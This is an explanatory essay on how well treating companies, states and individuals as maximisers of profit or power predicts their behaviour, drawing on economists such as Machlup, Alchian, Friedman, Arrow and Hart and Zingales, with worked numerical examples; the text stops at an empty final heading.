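# Nations, companies and individuals as maximisers of profit or power: how well the approximation predicts

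## What it means to call an organisation a maximiser

To call a company, a state or a person a maximiser is to predict its behaviour by assuming that it seeks as much as possible of one thing, usually profit or power, whatever it says its aims are. Economists routinely treat firms this way, some scholars of international politics treat states this way, and most people sometimes make the same assumption about landlords and ministers. People also often apply it to AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best level available, because several of them declare a public mission but also have investors to satisfy.

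People who use the assumption have often doubted it. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Yet he thought the people of his time were mostly "impure" egoists, as *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) pointed out. Edgeworth therefore limited the principle to war and contract, where moral feeling seemed too weak to matter much. Most present-day users probably also think the assumption is false in general but close enough in some settings. Whether it is close enough depends on exactly what they are claiming.

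### Terms

An actor's *objective* is the quantity that, according to a given theory, its choices make as large as possible. The objective might be profit for a ferry company, control of the strait for a state bordering a busy strait, and lifetime earnings for a surgeon choosing between posts.

A *scalar objective* is one that an analyst can write as a single number, and so use to rank any two outcomes. The ferry company, for example, can rank two timetables by how much money each would make. A surgeon who cares about both pay and free weekends has a scalar objective only if there is some rate at which the surgeon would trade one for the other. Ten more frigates or a new ally would strengthen a state, but an analyst cannot use "it maximises power" to predict which the state will choose until someone defines an index of strength. A cabinet, or any other group, also may not have one consistent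 ranking of outcomes.

*Profit* is revenue minus cost. Over several years it means the expected sum of each year's profit, with later years counted for less: E[π₀] + E[π₁]/(1+r) + E[π₂]/(1+r)² and so on, where πₜ is profit in year t and r is the discount rate. A ferry company that loses money every January to keep its summer passengers may be maximising that sum. The nearest equivalent for the state is toll revenue from the strait minus the cost of the patrols, and for the surgeon it is earnings minus the cost of training.

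*Power* is the ability to get one's way against others. Analysts usually measure it by money, arms, computing capacity or control of decisions. A company has power if it owns the only deep berth, a state if its guns control the channel, and a surgeon if they sit on the committee that allots operating time.

An *as-if maximiser* is an actor whose choices match those of a maximiser, however it reaches them. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, used the example of a driver overtaking a truck. A full theory of overtaking involves the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration in reserve, but the driver simply judges whether there is room to pass. Similarly, the ferry manager may set fares by habit, the state may copy a neighbour's fleet and the surgeon may follow a mentor's advice, and all three may make the choices that careful calculation would have recommended.

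A *first-order approximation* is a simple model meant to predict the direction and rough size of behaviour while leaving out smaller influences. If fuel doubles in price, the profit assumption implies fewer sailings and higher fares. If a hostile neighbour arms, the power assumption implies more patrol boats. If a distant hospital offers twice the pay, the earnings assumption implies that the surgeon is more likely to move. These forecasts leave out influences such as the owner's attachment to an island route, the state's habit of keeping treaties, and the surgeon's ageing parents.

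The omissions cost little profit if the resulting choice is close to the best one. Suppose the ferry company has no cost per passenger and sells 100 − p tickets a day at a fare of p. Its daily profit is p(100 − p), which peaks at 2,500 when the fare is 50. Profit falls to 2,475 at a fare of 55 and 2,400 at a fare of 60, so a fare 10% too high loses 1% of profit, and a fare 20% too high loses 4%. This is a *second-order loss*, which grows with the square of the error and so is small when the error is small. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) argues that exact maximisation is an uninteresting hypothesis because hardly any firm achieves it. He considers it more useful to test whether firms nearly maximise, with the profit they give up as the natural measure.

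That lesson is less helpful for predicting the fare. Near the top of the profit curve, a company has little incentive to set exactly the best fare, so habit or principle can change its behaviour a great deal with little loss of profit. A company can therefore earn close to the maximum profit while behaving quite differently from how a maximiser would.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says a company "just maximises profit" may be making a claim about motive (the people who run it want profit), about choices (it does what a maximiser would do), or about responses (when incentives change, its behaviour shifts in the predicted direction). One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A surgeon may want money and be bad at getting it. A ferry manager may care only about the islanders but, because the company is close to bankruptcy, set the same fares a profit-seeker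 would. A charity that maximises nothing will still use less gas when the price rises.

Evidence about motive has to come from inside the organisation, from private correspondence, minutes, and especially what decision-makers give up when they believe nobody will notice. Interviews help less, since people have reasons to describe themselves favourably. The most informative decisions are *conflict cases*, in which an actor has to choose between its stated principle and its profit or power. When the same action serves both, an observer can't tell which mattered.

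Testing the claim about choices requires knowing what else the actor could have done and what that would have earned. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to do this with data about what firms buy and sell. If yₜ is the firm's plan in year t (outputs positive, inputs negative) and pₜ is that year's prices, a profit maximiser must satisfy pₜ·yₜ ≥ pₜ·yₛ for every other plan yₛ in the record. In other words, this year's plan must earn at least as much at this year's prices as any plan from another year would. If the ferry company earned £1.00 million this year, but last year's timetable would have earned £1.04 million at this year's prices, the company could have earned 4% more. Varian suggested 5% as a reasonable line between firms that more or less optimise and firms that don't.

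A firm that maximises profit can still fail the test if the better plan comes from a later year, because it may not yet have known how to carry that plan out. Passing shows only that the firm's record would be profit-maximising under some possible technology, not that the firm had that technology. Costs pose a more awkward problem. *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* (Armstrong and Huck, 2010) notes that researchers rarely observe what one more unit costs a firm to make, and that much empirical work infers this figure from prices by assuming that the firm maximises profit. Cost figures obtained that way cannot be used as evidence that it does.

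Testing the claim about responses requires a change from outside the actor, such as a tax, a tariff or a wage rise, and a comparison of conduct before and after. Economists rely on this claim most often. ESSEC Knowledge's *Firms Maximize Profits* rejects its own title in the first sentence, because many businesses sacrifice profit to save jobs or spare the environment. It still defends the assumption because it shows, for example, why a carbon tax would make even the most selfish producer pollute less.

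Machlup was stricter about how far this goes, and distinguished four questions: what cotton textiles will cost, what the X Corporation will charge, how a wage increase will affect the price of cotton textiles, and how the X Corporation will change its own prices when wages rise. In Machlup's view, ordinary price theory can answer only the third. For the fourth it gives a guess that the facts may well overturn, and for the first two, which concern price levels, it gives no answer. This is partly because in an industry with many firms, it is enough for some of them to react as the theory predicts. When there are few firms, the peculiarities of each affect the result, so the analyst needs to know much more about them. Forecasting what one government or one AI developer will do is like forecasting what the X Corporation will do.

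Correctly predicting how an organisation will respond also does not show what motivates it. Milton Friedman argued that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the predictions come out right. His argument is a defence of claims about what organisations choose and how they respond, and provides no evidence about what anyone wants.

### How the theory becomes empty

A company gives a million pounds to a hospital. A critic objects that profit maximisers do not do that, and a defender replies that the gift was really publicity. If the company had kept the money, the defender would have called that profit-seeking too. Because the defender would count any action as profit-seeking, calling the company a profit maximiser does not help predict what it will do next.

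Sen pointed out that if a person's interest is defined as whatever that person chooses, then the egoist, the "raving altruist" and the militant all maximise their own utility in an "enchanted world of definitions". Joseph Butler had already attacked the general form of this argument in sermons of the 1720s.

The publicity explanation is hard to rule out in general because it is sometimes true. Armstrong and Huck gave the similar case of a firm that fights every new entrant at whatever cost, which looks irrational but may be very profitable if it scares off the next one. It is sensible to test the publicity explanation against predictions that could fail. If the gift was publicity, the company should announce it, give where its customers live, and give less when ordinary advertising gets cheaper.

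Economists use *revealed preference* to test whether any objective could explain a set of choices. An actor who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper has shown that it prefers the one it bought. Suppose that in one year ships cost 2 and aircraft cost 1, and the coastal state buys 4 ships and 1 aircraft for 9 when it could have bought 1 ship and 4 aircraft for 6. The next year the prices swap, and it buys 1 ship and 4 aircraft for 9 when 4 ships and 1 aircraft would have cost 6. The first purchase shows a strict preference for 4 ships and 1 aircraft over the other bundle, and the second shows the reverse, so no fixed objective on which more equipment is better can produce both.

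Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey what follows from this idea in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. The central result, a 1967 theorem by Sydney Afriat, is that some well-behaved objective fits a buyer's record unless the record contains a cycle of this kind. Without the condition that more is better, the idea could not be tested, because an actor indifferent between all outcomes could have made any choices.

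Consistency is a much weaker property than profit-seeking, so a consistently selfless person would also pass the test. A state that clearly fails may still be a maximiser, because its tastes may have changed between the two purchases, perhaps because a war broke out. Sen thought this made real-life tests very hard to carry out. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and some who thought it plainly false.

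The claim that an organisation is a maximiser becomes testable when the analyst names the objective, the time horizon and the prediction before looking at the outcome. "Profit" is too vague an objective. Machlup listed over a dozen things that a firm might be maximising, including the present value of all future profits, the growth rate of sales, and sales subject to satisfactory profit, and these can imply different conduct. An analyst might instead assume that a ferry company maximises discounted profit over five years, and predict that it will drop its island route by autumn if the route's subsidy ends in March. If the company is still running the route at a loss three years later, the forecast was wrong, even if someone then explains the losses as an investment in goodwill.

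### Where profit and power part

Profit and power are different objectives, even though money buys influence and influence protects income. Machlup's list of reasons why firms fall short of maximum profit includes the desire of the people in control to stay in control, and the pursuit of status and power for their own sake. A founder who turns down cheap capital because new shares would dilute the founder's votes is giving up profit for power. So is a state that keeps a loss-making shipyard open in case of war, or a surgeon who takes a pay cut to run the department. An owner who sells a company at the top of the market does the opposite, giving up control for money.

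Power, unlike profit, is also relative. A price war that costs the ferry company £1 million and its only rival £3 million reduces the company's profit but may increase its power. Armstrong and Huck reported that when managers care about doing better than their peers, industries with few firms are often more competitive than standard theory implies. A forecaster who can choose between profit and power after the event is using the empty theory again, with two quantities instead of one.

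### The rival models

*Satisficing* means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A house seller who has settled on £300,000 and accepts the first offer above it is satisficing. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who discussed business decisions in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978). The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings summarise Simon's rational person as someone with incomplete information and limited powers of calculation who aims for a satisfactory level instead of maximising anything. Machlup complained that this predicts too little. If a surcharge is added to import duties, the profit assumption implies that imports fall, while a theory of satisfied firms implies nothing definite. Machlup admitted that the comparison was unfair, and it overlooks part of Simon's account, in which a firm that falls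 short of its target starts searching for alternatives and lowers the target if it finds none. This suggests that satisficing firms react strongly to bad news and weakly to opportunities, a pattern that a maximiser would not show.

An *agency problem* is the gap between what owners or citizens want and what those who act for them do. Managers may prefer a larger staff, a better car or higher sales to higher profit, and officials may prefer a larger ministry. Models of agency problems still assume maximising, but by the people inside the organisation. One such model, in which managers maximise sales as long as profit is satisfactory, can explain why some firms have not reacted to certain cost increases. Machlup noted that managers may also pursue profit more keenly than owners do, because wealthy owners may indulge their principles while hired managers attend single-mindedly to the business.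 In Machlup's account, managers' freedom depends mostly on whether they have urgent worries about earnings, and much less on how closely the owners watch them.

A *constrained maximiser* first rules out options that plainly break its principles, then takes the most profitable or empowering of the rest. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, recommended something close to this when he argued that executives should make as much money as possible within the rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". As a model of conduct, constrained maximisation differs from plain maximisation only where a principle clearly rules out an option. Precise principles therefore constrain an actor more than vague ones, which it can usually argue its way around. The forecaster also has to list the constraints in advance, because otherwise almost any behaviour could be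 explained afterwards by adding a constraint.

The last type is the *actor with a real mission*, whose objective is something outside itself, such as a cure or a cause. Armstrong and Huck described a case in which an American regulator gave weight to such a motive. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission approved the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, which were both researching treatments for the same rare disease. The danger was that a monopolist would develop a treatment more slowly, but one factor in the decision was that the proposed chief executive had two children with the disease.

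Actors with a mission are hard to identify from outside, because money and influence help with nearly any mission, so a sincere organisation will collect both. Machlup quoted Kenneth Boulding's question of whether managers maximise profit subject to morality or virtue subject to satisfactory profit, and doubted that an answer would yield any predictions. But the answer should help predict what a comfortable firm does with a windfall it does not need. A constrained profit maximiser will put the money wherever the permitted return is highest, self-interested managers will hire more staff, and a satisficer will carry on much as before. An actor with a mission will spend it on the mission, including the parts that bring in no customers or recognition.

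## Theory: why competition might produce maximisers

Companies might behave like profit maximisers even if nobody running them is trying to maximise profit. According to the *selection argument*, competition removes actors that do not maximise, so the survivors look like maximisers. If so, a forecaster can predict what companies will do without knowing what their managers want or how they decide. Economists proposed two versions of the argument in the early 1950s, one much stronger than the other.

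### Survival by realised profit

The weaker version comes from *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). Alchian argued that managers cannot use "maximise profit" as a guide to action, because they cannot foresee the future and have to choose between ranges of possible outcomes. If one plan has a higher average profit but might end in a heavy loss, and another has a lower average and little risk, there is no fact about which is "the maximum". Ranking them by average profit ignores the risk.

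A company that keeps losing money eventually fails. In Alchian's account, a company needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, and it makes no difference whether they come from calculation, habit or luck. It also only has to do better than its actual competitors, which may all be badly run.

Alchian imagined motorists who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no driver has changed route.

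The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose one firm makes a chair with 6 hours of labour and £40 of machinery, and another uses 4 hours and £60. At £10 an hour, both chairs cost £100. At £12 an hour, they cost £112 and £108. If chairs sell for £110, the first firm loses money and eventually closes, and the average labour per chair falls. A textbook maximiser would have reduced its labour per chair deliberately, but here neither firm changed how it makes chairs. Alchian concluded that asking employers whether they adjust their workforce when wages rise cannot refute the standard theory of wages and employment. As with Machlup's X Corporation, though, the prediction does not imply that any particular firm will change.

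A company's long survival is also weak evidence of good management unless we know how many companies started out with it. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

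Alchian believed that managers, rather than acting at random, copy whatever seems to have worked for others, such as a customary mark-up or a habit of following a rival's price. Sometimes they copy badly and so innovate by accident. They also learn by trial and error, but this leads to the best policy only if they can tell whether each trial was an improvement, and if every step towards the best policy is itself an improvement. Alchian compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper that can climb to the top of one rock but not to the top of the pile, because it would have to go down first. When conditions keep changing, managers cannot even tell whether the new policy caused the better result. Alchian therefore thought economists could predict which of the policies actually tried would do well, but might be wrong to assume that the winners would be close to the best possible.

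### The as-if version

Milton Friedman made the stronger claim, in a 1953 essay on method, that firms behave as if they were rationally maximising expected returns and knew all the relevant facts about cost and demand. He allowed that "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" may actually drive managers. But he argued that a business gains resources and expands when its behaviour happens to match what an informed maximiser would do, and loses resources when it does not.

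For Friedman's argument to hold, companies must end up near the best possible policy, whereas Alchian's companies only had to beat their rivals. Stephen Enke had suggested in 1951 that if companies compete hard enough, only those that have optimised, by skill or luck, will earn the profits they need to survive (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

Friedman gave more weight to economists' experience than to the selection argument. They had applied the hypothesis to countless specific problems without seeing it contradicted, though he admitted that this evidence was scattered and very hard to document.

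For selection to turn blind choices into maximising ones, several things have to be true:

- Some firms already behave in the most profitable way, or close to it. Competition cannot favour a policy that nobody has tried.
- Firms keep their habits. If a firm priced well last year by luck and will guess again this year, its growth does nothing to spread good pricing.
- Badly run firms shrink or close before conditions change so much that different habits become the best ones.
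- Money follows profit. Friedman allowed that a loss-making business can survive if somebody adds resources from outside.

These conditions often fail. Governments subsidise shipyards, investors can fund an AI developer for years before it makes a profit, and states seldom cease to exist. A modern defence of Alchian, the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?*, gives an example of weak competitive pressure. Richard Thaler and Cade Massey had found that American football teams overvalue the earliest picks in the annual draft of new players. They explained this to the owner of the Washington team, who traded for an earlier pick anyway to get a quarterback. The team survived despite the quarterback's repeated injuries and a string of losing seasons.

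### Predictions that need no maximiser

The theory of rational choice predicts that people will buy less of a good when its price rises. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that this prediction requires neither maximising nor selection. If a buyer with 100 to spend on bread and cheese, each costing 1 per unit, picks at random from all the combinations that use up the money, any amount of bread from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the average is 50. If the price of bread doubles to 2, the buyer can afford at most 50, and the average falls to 25. A large group of such buyers will therefore buy less bread when its price rises, although none of them has any preferences.

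A buyer with income I who spends a share α of it on bread at price p gets αI/p units. Peck (2006) points out that if α varies at random, average purchases are the average of α times I/p, which is what a maximiser with one common type of preferences would buy. An observer who saw only total purchases could not tell random buyers from maximisers. Peck (2004) explains that Becker also considered buyers who try to keep buying what they bought before. If bread and cheese each cost 1, someone who spends an income of 100 on 60 units of bread and 40 of cheese would need 160 to buy the same amounts after the price of bread doubled, so they would have to cut back on something.

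The result is much less impressive for individuals. If each random buyer chooses afresh after the price change, one in four will buy *more* bread than before. The size of the response also comes only from the arithmetic, so the model implies the same halving for salt and restaurant meals, though people would probably cut back on restaurant meals far more than on salt.

*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* argues that the defence of rational choice built on this model is weak in several senses and has had a bad influence on the design of experiments. Econlib notes that the defence works only for changes that directly affect people's options. It also cites Israel Kirzner's 1962 reply that not everyone in a market can take prices as given, so at least some people must be acting purposefully. This matters for companies because one that sets its own price has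 no budget line forcing it to respond to higher costs, so it can leave the price unchanged and earn less.

### Entry, moving prices and spite

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked which conditions would make Friedman's conclusion follow. Firms must have lasting habits, which rules out the "random chance" on Friedman's list. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which Friedman's conclusion holds. In the model, prices are fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. One type of firm is then the most profitable in all circumstances, and it grows until it dominates the market.

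Prices change, however, when one type of firm takes over an industry. In the chair example, the firm that relies on machinery wins when wages reach £12. But if it and others like it replace enough labour, wages might fall to £8, making the labour-heavy chair cheaper, at £88 rather than £92. Blume and Easley describe a similar result from their earlier work. If the economy settles down, only profit maximisers remain, but it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

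Non-maximisers can also persist in an industry because new ones keep entering it. Suppose that 100 firms open every year, half of them maximisers, and that each year 5% of maximisers and 10% of the others close. The numbers eventually level off at 1,000 maximisers and 500 others, so non-maximisers remain a third of the industry even though they fail at twice the rate. They would disappear only if no new ones opened, perhaps because founders had learned from earlier failures.

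When a few firms dominate a market, maximising profit may make a firm less likely to survive. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm can outlast maximisers by giving up some profit to reduce theirs by more. Suppose two ferry companies share a route, the fare is 100 minus the total number of tickets they sell, and each passenger costs 10 to carry. If each company maximises profit given what the other sells, both sell 30 tickets and earn 900. Now suppose one commits to selling 66. The other's most profitable response is to sell 12, which brings the fare down to 22. The first company then earns 792, which is 108 less than before, while its rival earns 144, which is 756 less. If they compete until one fails, the first is likely to outlast its rival.

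Luck can also protect weak firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, which introduces a collection of papers on how organisations change, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends partly on skill and partly on luck. If luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme, the outstanding performers are increasingly the lucky ones over time, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. The same introduction reports simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which a weaker strategy that was established early often held off a stronger one.

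### A maximiser that is certain to fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, challenged the argument at a more basic level. In their model, a firm starts with a cash reserve, earns a random amount each period, and closes if the reserve runs out. The manager decides how much to pay out to the owners. A profit maximiser maximises the expected discounted sum of these payouts.

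Each extra pound in the reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but by a smaller amount as the reserve grows. At some level, b*, another pound kept in the firm is worth exactly a pound to the owners. The maximiser therefore pays out nothing while the reserve is below b* and pays out any excess above it, so the reserve never exceeds b*. Given unlimited time, a run of losses long enough to exhaust the reserve will occur with probability 1, and the expected time until the maximiser fails is finite.

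A more cautious firm can do better. Suppose it pays out a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings m. If it starts with a reserve of y and the yearly variance of its earnings is s, its chance of surviving for ever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s].

With average earnings of £1 million a year, a standard deviation of £1 million, payouts of £500,000 and a starting reserve of £2 million, the chance is 86%. With a reserve of £4 million it is 98%.

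In Dutta and Radner's model, a manager who hoards cash can still attract investors, because firms differ in how productive they are. If the going return is £1.10 in present value for each pound invested, and an unusually good firm could deliver £1.30, its manager can hoard some cash and still offer investors £1.10. With new firms entering in every period, the proportion of maximisers among all surviving firms eventually falls towards zero. The conclusion fails if competitors can copy the best technology instantly and without limit, since investors then have no reason to accept less than the maximum. The model also leaves out takeovers, and Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of one might limit hoarding.

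How much this matters depends on how long the maximiser takes to fail. For the firm above, with a discount rate of 5%, the best reserve in the simplest version of the model is about £3.6 million, and a firm with that reserve can expect to last about 620 years. With a standard deviation of £2 million and a discount rate of 10%, the expected life is under 30 years. The objection therefore matters little in practice for a steady business such as a water company, but it is serious for a risky one with impatient owners. In both cases, the maximiser behaves just as the profit assumption predicts until it fails.

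### Whether accurate beliefs win

If the selection argument is right, investors and managers who predict the future badly will lose their money to those who predict it well. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that this happens if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event, and everyone is equally patient.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. One trader believes this, while another thinks the chance of rain is 60%. Every day, each divides their savings between bets on rain and bets on dry weather in proportion to their beliefs. Over one wet day and one dry day, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by (0.6/0.5) × (0.4/0.5) = 0.96. If they start out equal, then after 50 wet days and 50 dry ones the mistaken trader has 13p for every pound the other has.

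That is fast if bets pay out daily, but after ten rounds the mistaken trader still has 82p for every pound. A company that decides once a year whether to build a plant could be this wrong for a decade and fall less than a fifth behind.

Patience matters as well as accuracy. If an accurate trader saves 95% of their wealth in each round and a mistaken one saves 98%, the mistaken trader ends up richer. When markets are incomplete, accuracy can be a disadvantage. Blume and Easley explain that optimists may push the price of an asset so high that people with correct beliefs sensibly decide to save less. Their share of wealth then shrinks, and the optimists come to dominate the market.

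### Mistakes that cost the firm very little

Even if selection worked exactly as Friedman described, it would penalise errors only through the profit they lose, and a sizeable error can lose very little, as in the example of the ferry fares. In work published in 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen described behaviour as *near-rational* if it departs from maximising but loses very little for whoever does it. They argued that such behaviour can still have large effects on the economy. For example, if many firms leave their prices unchanged after a fall in the money supply, each loses little profit, but together they can cause a recession.

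A single firm is enough to show the effect on others. Suppose it faces the same demand as the ferry company, selling 100 − p units at a price of p, but each unit costs 20 to make. Its profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of 60. The last column below gives the customers' gain, which is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Customers' gain |
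|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 46 | 1,564 | 1,058 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 66 | 34 | 1,564 | 578 |

A firm that charges 66 loses 36, or 2.25% of its profit, but sells 15% less, and its customers lose 222. A firm that charges 54 also loses 36, but its customers gain 258. An investor who looks only at profits cannot tell the two firms apart, so selection by profit puts equally little pressure on both.

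That pressure is very weak. Suppose firms grow by reinvesting all their profits, and a firm with the best price grows by 10% a year. A firm that earns 2.25% less profit will grow by 9.775%. After ten years it will be about 2% smaller than its rival, and it will take roughly 340 years to fall to half its rival's size. Costs and tastes will have changed many times by then. Competition could be harsher, for instance if profits were so thin that losing the same amount of money would force a firm to close.

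The same arithmetic applies to predictions of how firms respond to change. If the cost of each unit rises from 20 to 32, the best price rises from 60 to 66. A firm that keeps charging 60 earns 1,120 instead of 1,156, a loss of about 3%. So a firm can ignore a 60% rise in its unit costs and still be well within Varian's 5% margin. Where selection is weak, firms can keep making errors of this size indefinitely, and most of the effect falls on their customers, workers and suppliers.

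## Theory: why an organisation may have no single objective

A company is a group of people who may want different things, and a group can choose inconsistently even when every member is consistent. When that happens, no objective fits all of the company's choices, whether profit, power or anything else. The selection argument leaves this out because it treats a company as having a policy of its own, which then succeeds or fails in the market.

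### A board that votes in a circle

Suppose the ferry company can afford one of three projects: a faster ship, a special dividend or a new terminal. Three factions have one vote each on its board, and they rank the projects like this:

| Faction | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Ship | Dividend | Terminal |
| Investors | Dividend | Terminal | Ship |
| Staff | Terminal | Ship | Dividend |

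The founders and staff choose the ship over the dividend, the founders and investors choose the dividend over the terminal, and the investors and staff choose the terminal over the ship, each time by two votes to one. No single numerical objective can represent these choices, because it would have to rank the ship above the dividend, the dividend above the terminal, and the terminal above the ship. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

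A board can still reach a decision by voting between two of the options and then putting the winner against the third, but the result depends on the order. Whichever option is left out of the first vote wins the second. If the board starts with the ship and the dividend, for example, it ends up choosing the terminal. An outsider who saw the terminal go up might infer that the company cares more about capacity than cash, but it was built because the chair left it until the second vote.

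Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule would not solve the problem in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five things one might want from a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works whatever rankings the members happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
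- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two, and not on where they put a third.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Giving points for first and second places, for example, always produces a ranking. But the board's order of the ship and the dividend can change when one director moves the terminal up or down in their own ranking, and directors can exploit this by misreporting what they want.

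The theorem implies that some combinations of preferences will cause trouble under any procedure, but many boards never have those combinations. If two of the three factions share the same ranking, majority voting reproduces it. Likewise, if a founder has most of the votes, the company's ranking is the founder's.

Members can also disagree widely without causing a cycle, provided they disagree over a single scale, such as an amount of money. Suppose the board is choosing whether to spend £5 million, £10 million or £20 million on a ship, and each faction has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. If the investors want £5 million, the staff £10 million and the founders £20 million, the board will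 choose £10 million in whatever order it votes. When the board must settle several things at once, such as the ship's size, home port and crew, usually no package beats all the others, and a suitable series of majority votes can lead to almost any package.

A fixed agenda makes a group's decisions predictable, but it does not give the group an objective. If the ferry board always votes on the ship and the dividend first, it will always choose the terminal. Now suppose the shipyard closes and the ship is no longer available. The board then chooses the dividend over the terminal. It has changed its choice because it lost an option it was going to reject, which a maximiser would never do.

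### When shareholders agree

Companies can agree on a single objective more easily than parliaments can, because their voters are mostly shareholders, who all want money. Under certain conditions, shareholders will vote unanimously for the most valuable plan even if they have very different needs.

Suppose two people each own half of a company that can pay out either £100,000 today or £121,000 next year. One is retired and wants cash now, while the other is saving. If the interest rate is 10%, next year's payment is worth £110,000 today. The retired owner can borrow £55,000 against their half of it, which is better than receiving £50,000, so both owners vote to wait. Under this separation result, associated with the economist Irving Fisher, the company should choose the plan with the highest present value, and each owner can then borrow or save to suit themselves. The result depends on owners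 being able to borrow and save at the same rate. If the retired owner had to pay 25% to borrow, they could raise only £48,400 and would vote for the money today.

It also depends on the company affecting its shareholders only through their wealth. The ferry company with no cost per passenger earns most at a fare of 50, but a shareholder who owns 1% of it and travels once every five days would be better off with a fare of 40. Their share of the daily profit would fall from 25 to 24, while their average spending on tickets would fall from 10 a day to 8. Similarly, a shareholder who works on the ferries may want higher wages, and one who lives by the harbour may want cleaner fuel.

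Shareholders who also own a rival have a different reason to disagree. The two ferry companies that share a route each pay 10 to carry a passenger. When they compete, they sell 30 tickets each and make a combined profit of 1,800. Someone with equal stakes in both would prefer them to sell 45 tickets in total rather than 60, which would raise the combined profit to 2,025. Managers who served such shareholders would raise fares without any illegal agreement.

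### Shareholder welfare or market value

Even shareholders with no other connection to a company may care about the harm it does. Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that managers should therefore pursue what shareholders want overall, and find out what that is by letting them vote.

Friedman would answer that the owners can spend the profit on good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since shareholders can give away their dividends as well as the company can. But some harms are part of how the company earns its profit, and owners cannot cheaply undo them afterwards. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder who worries about mass shootings would probably achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profit to a campaign for gun control.

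In their model, a company can be clean or dirty. The dirty option earns more but does damage d to other people. Each shareholder puts a weight λ on that damage, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as if it were their own loss), and votes for the clean option if

clean profit > dirty profit − λd.

If the company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage, only shareholders with λ above 5/6 will vote for the clean option. If the damage were $200, shareholders with λ above 1/4 would vote for it.

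Such a company may end up dirty even if most of its shareholders would vote for clean. Suppose it is clean and worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for all the shares, and announces that after taking control it will buy out the remaining shareholders at $110. A small shareholder's decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so they may as well take the higher price, and the bid succeeds. Nobody has a matching incentive to clean up a dirty company, because the buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once it was clean. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". It is a reason to expect public companies to maximise profit whatever their owners value, even if inefficient firms survive.

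They acknowledge that American court decisions and takeover defences have made such bids much harder. They think some drift continues because many directors and fund managers mistakenly believe the law obliges them to maximise value.

Competition does not necessarily make the drift worse. Suppose a firm can make 100 units at a cost of 10 each with a dirty process or 14 each with a clean one. At a price of 20, the clean process earns its owners 400 less than the dirty one. At a price of 12, the clean process would lose money, so owners who refuse to pollute would close the firm and give up only the 200 they could have earned with the dirty process. Owners therefore give up less money for their principles when margins are thin, although employees who want to keep their jobs will prefer the dirty process to closure.

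Critics can reply that governments should deal with pollution and guns. This is a good answer where regulation works, but Hart and Zingales doubt that it works well enough, and some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a rule. Critics can also object that nobody can measure "shareholder welfare", so it gives managers an excuse to please themselves. Shareholder votes would help, but they bring back the problem of voting cycles. Henry Hansmann has argued that one benefit of giving votes to shareholders is that they are relatively alike in wanting profit, but their moral views are less alike. Hart and Zingales concede that if those views differ enough, maximising market value might be the best workable rule.

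Hart and Zingales's proposal is about what companies should do, and it predicts what they will do only where shareholders get to decide. In 2017 they thought American rules kept most moral questions from going to a shareholder vote. Their 2022 paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, reports a dramatic increase in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues. Some of that pressure was for actions that might lower market value, which is difficult to explain if shareholders want only money. Managers sometimes act before shareholders press them to. In slides for a 2019 talk, Zingales quoted Ed Stack, who ran the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, as saying "I don't really care what the financial implication is" about the decision to stop selling some guns.

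### The people who carry out the decision

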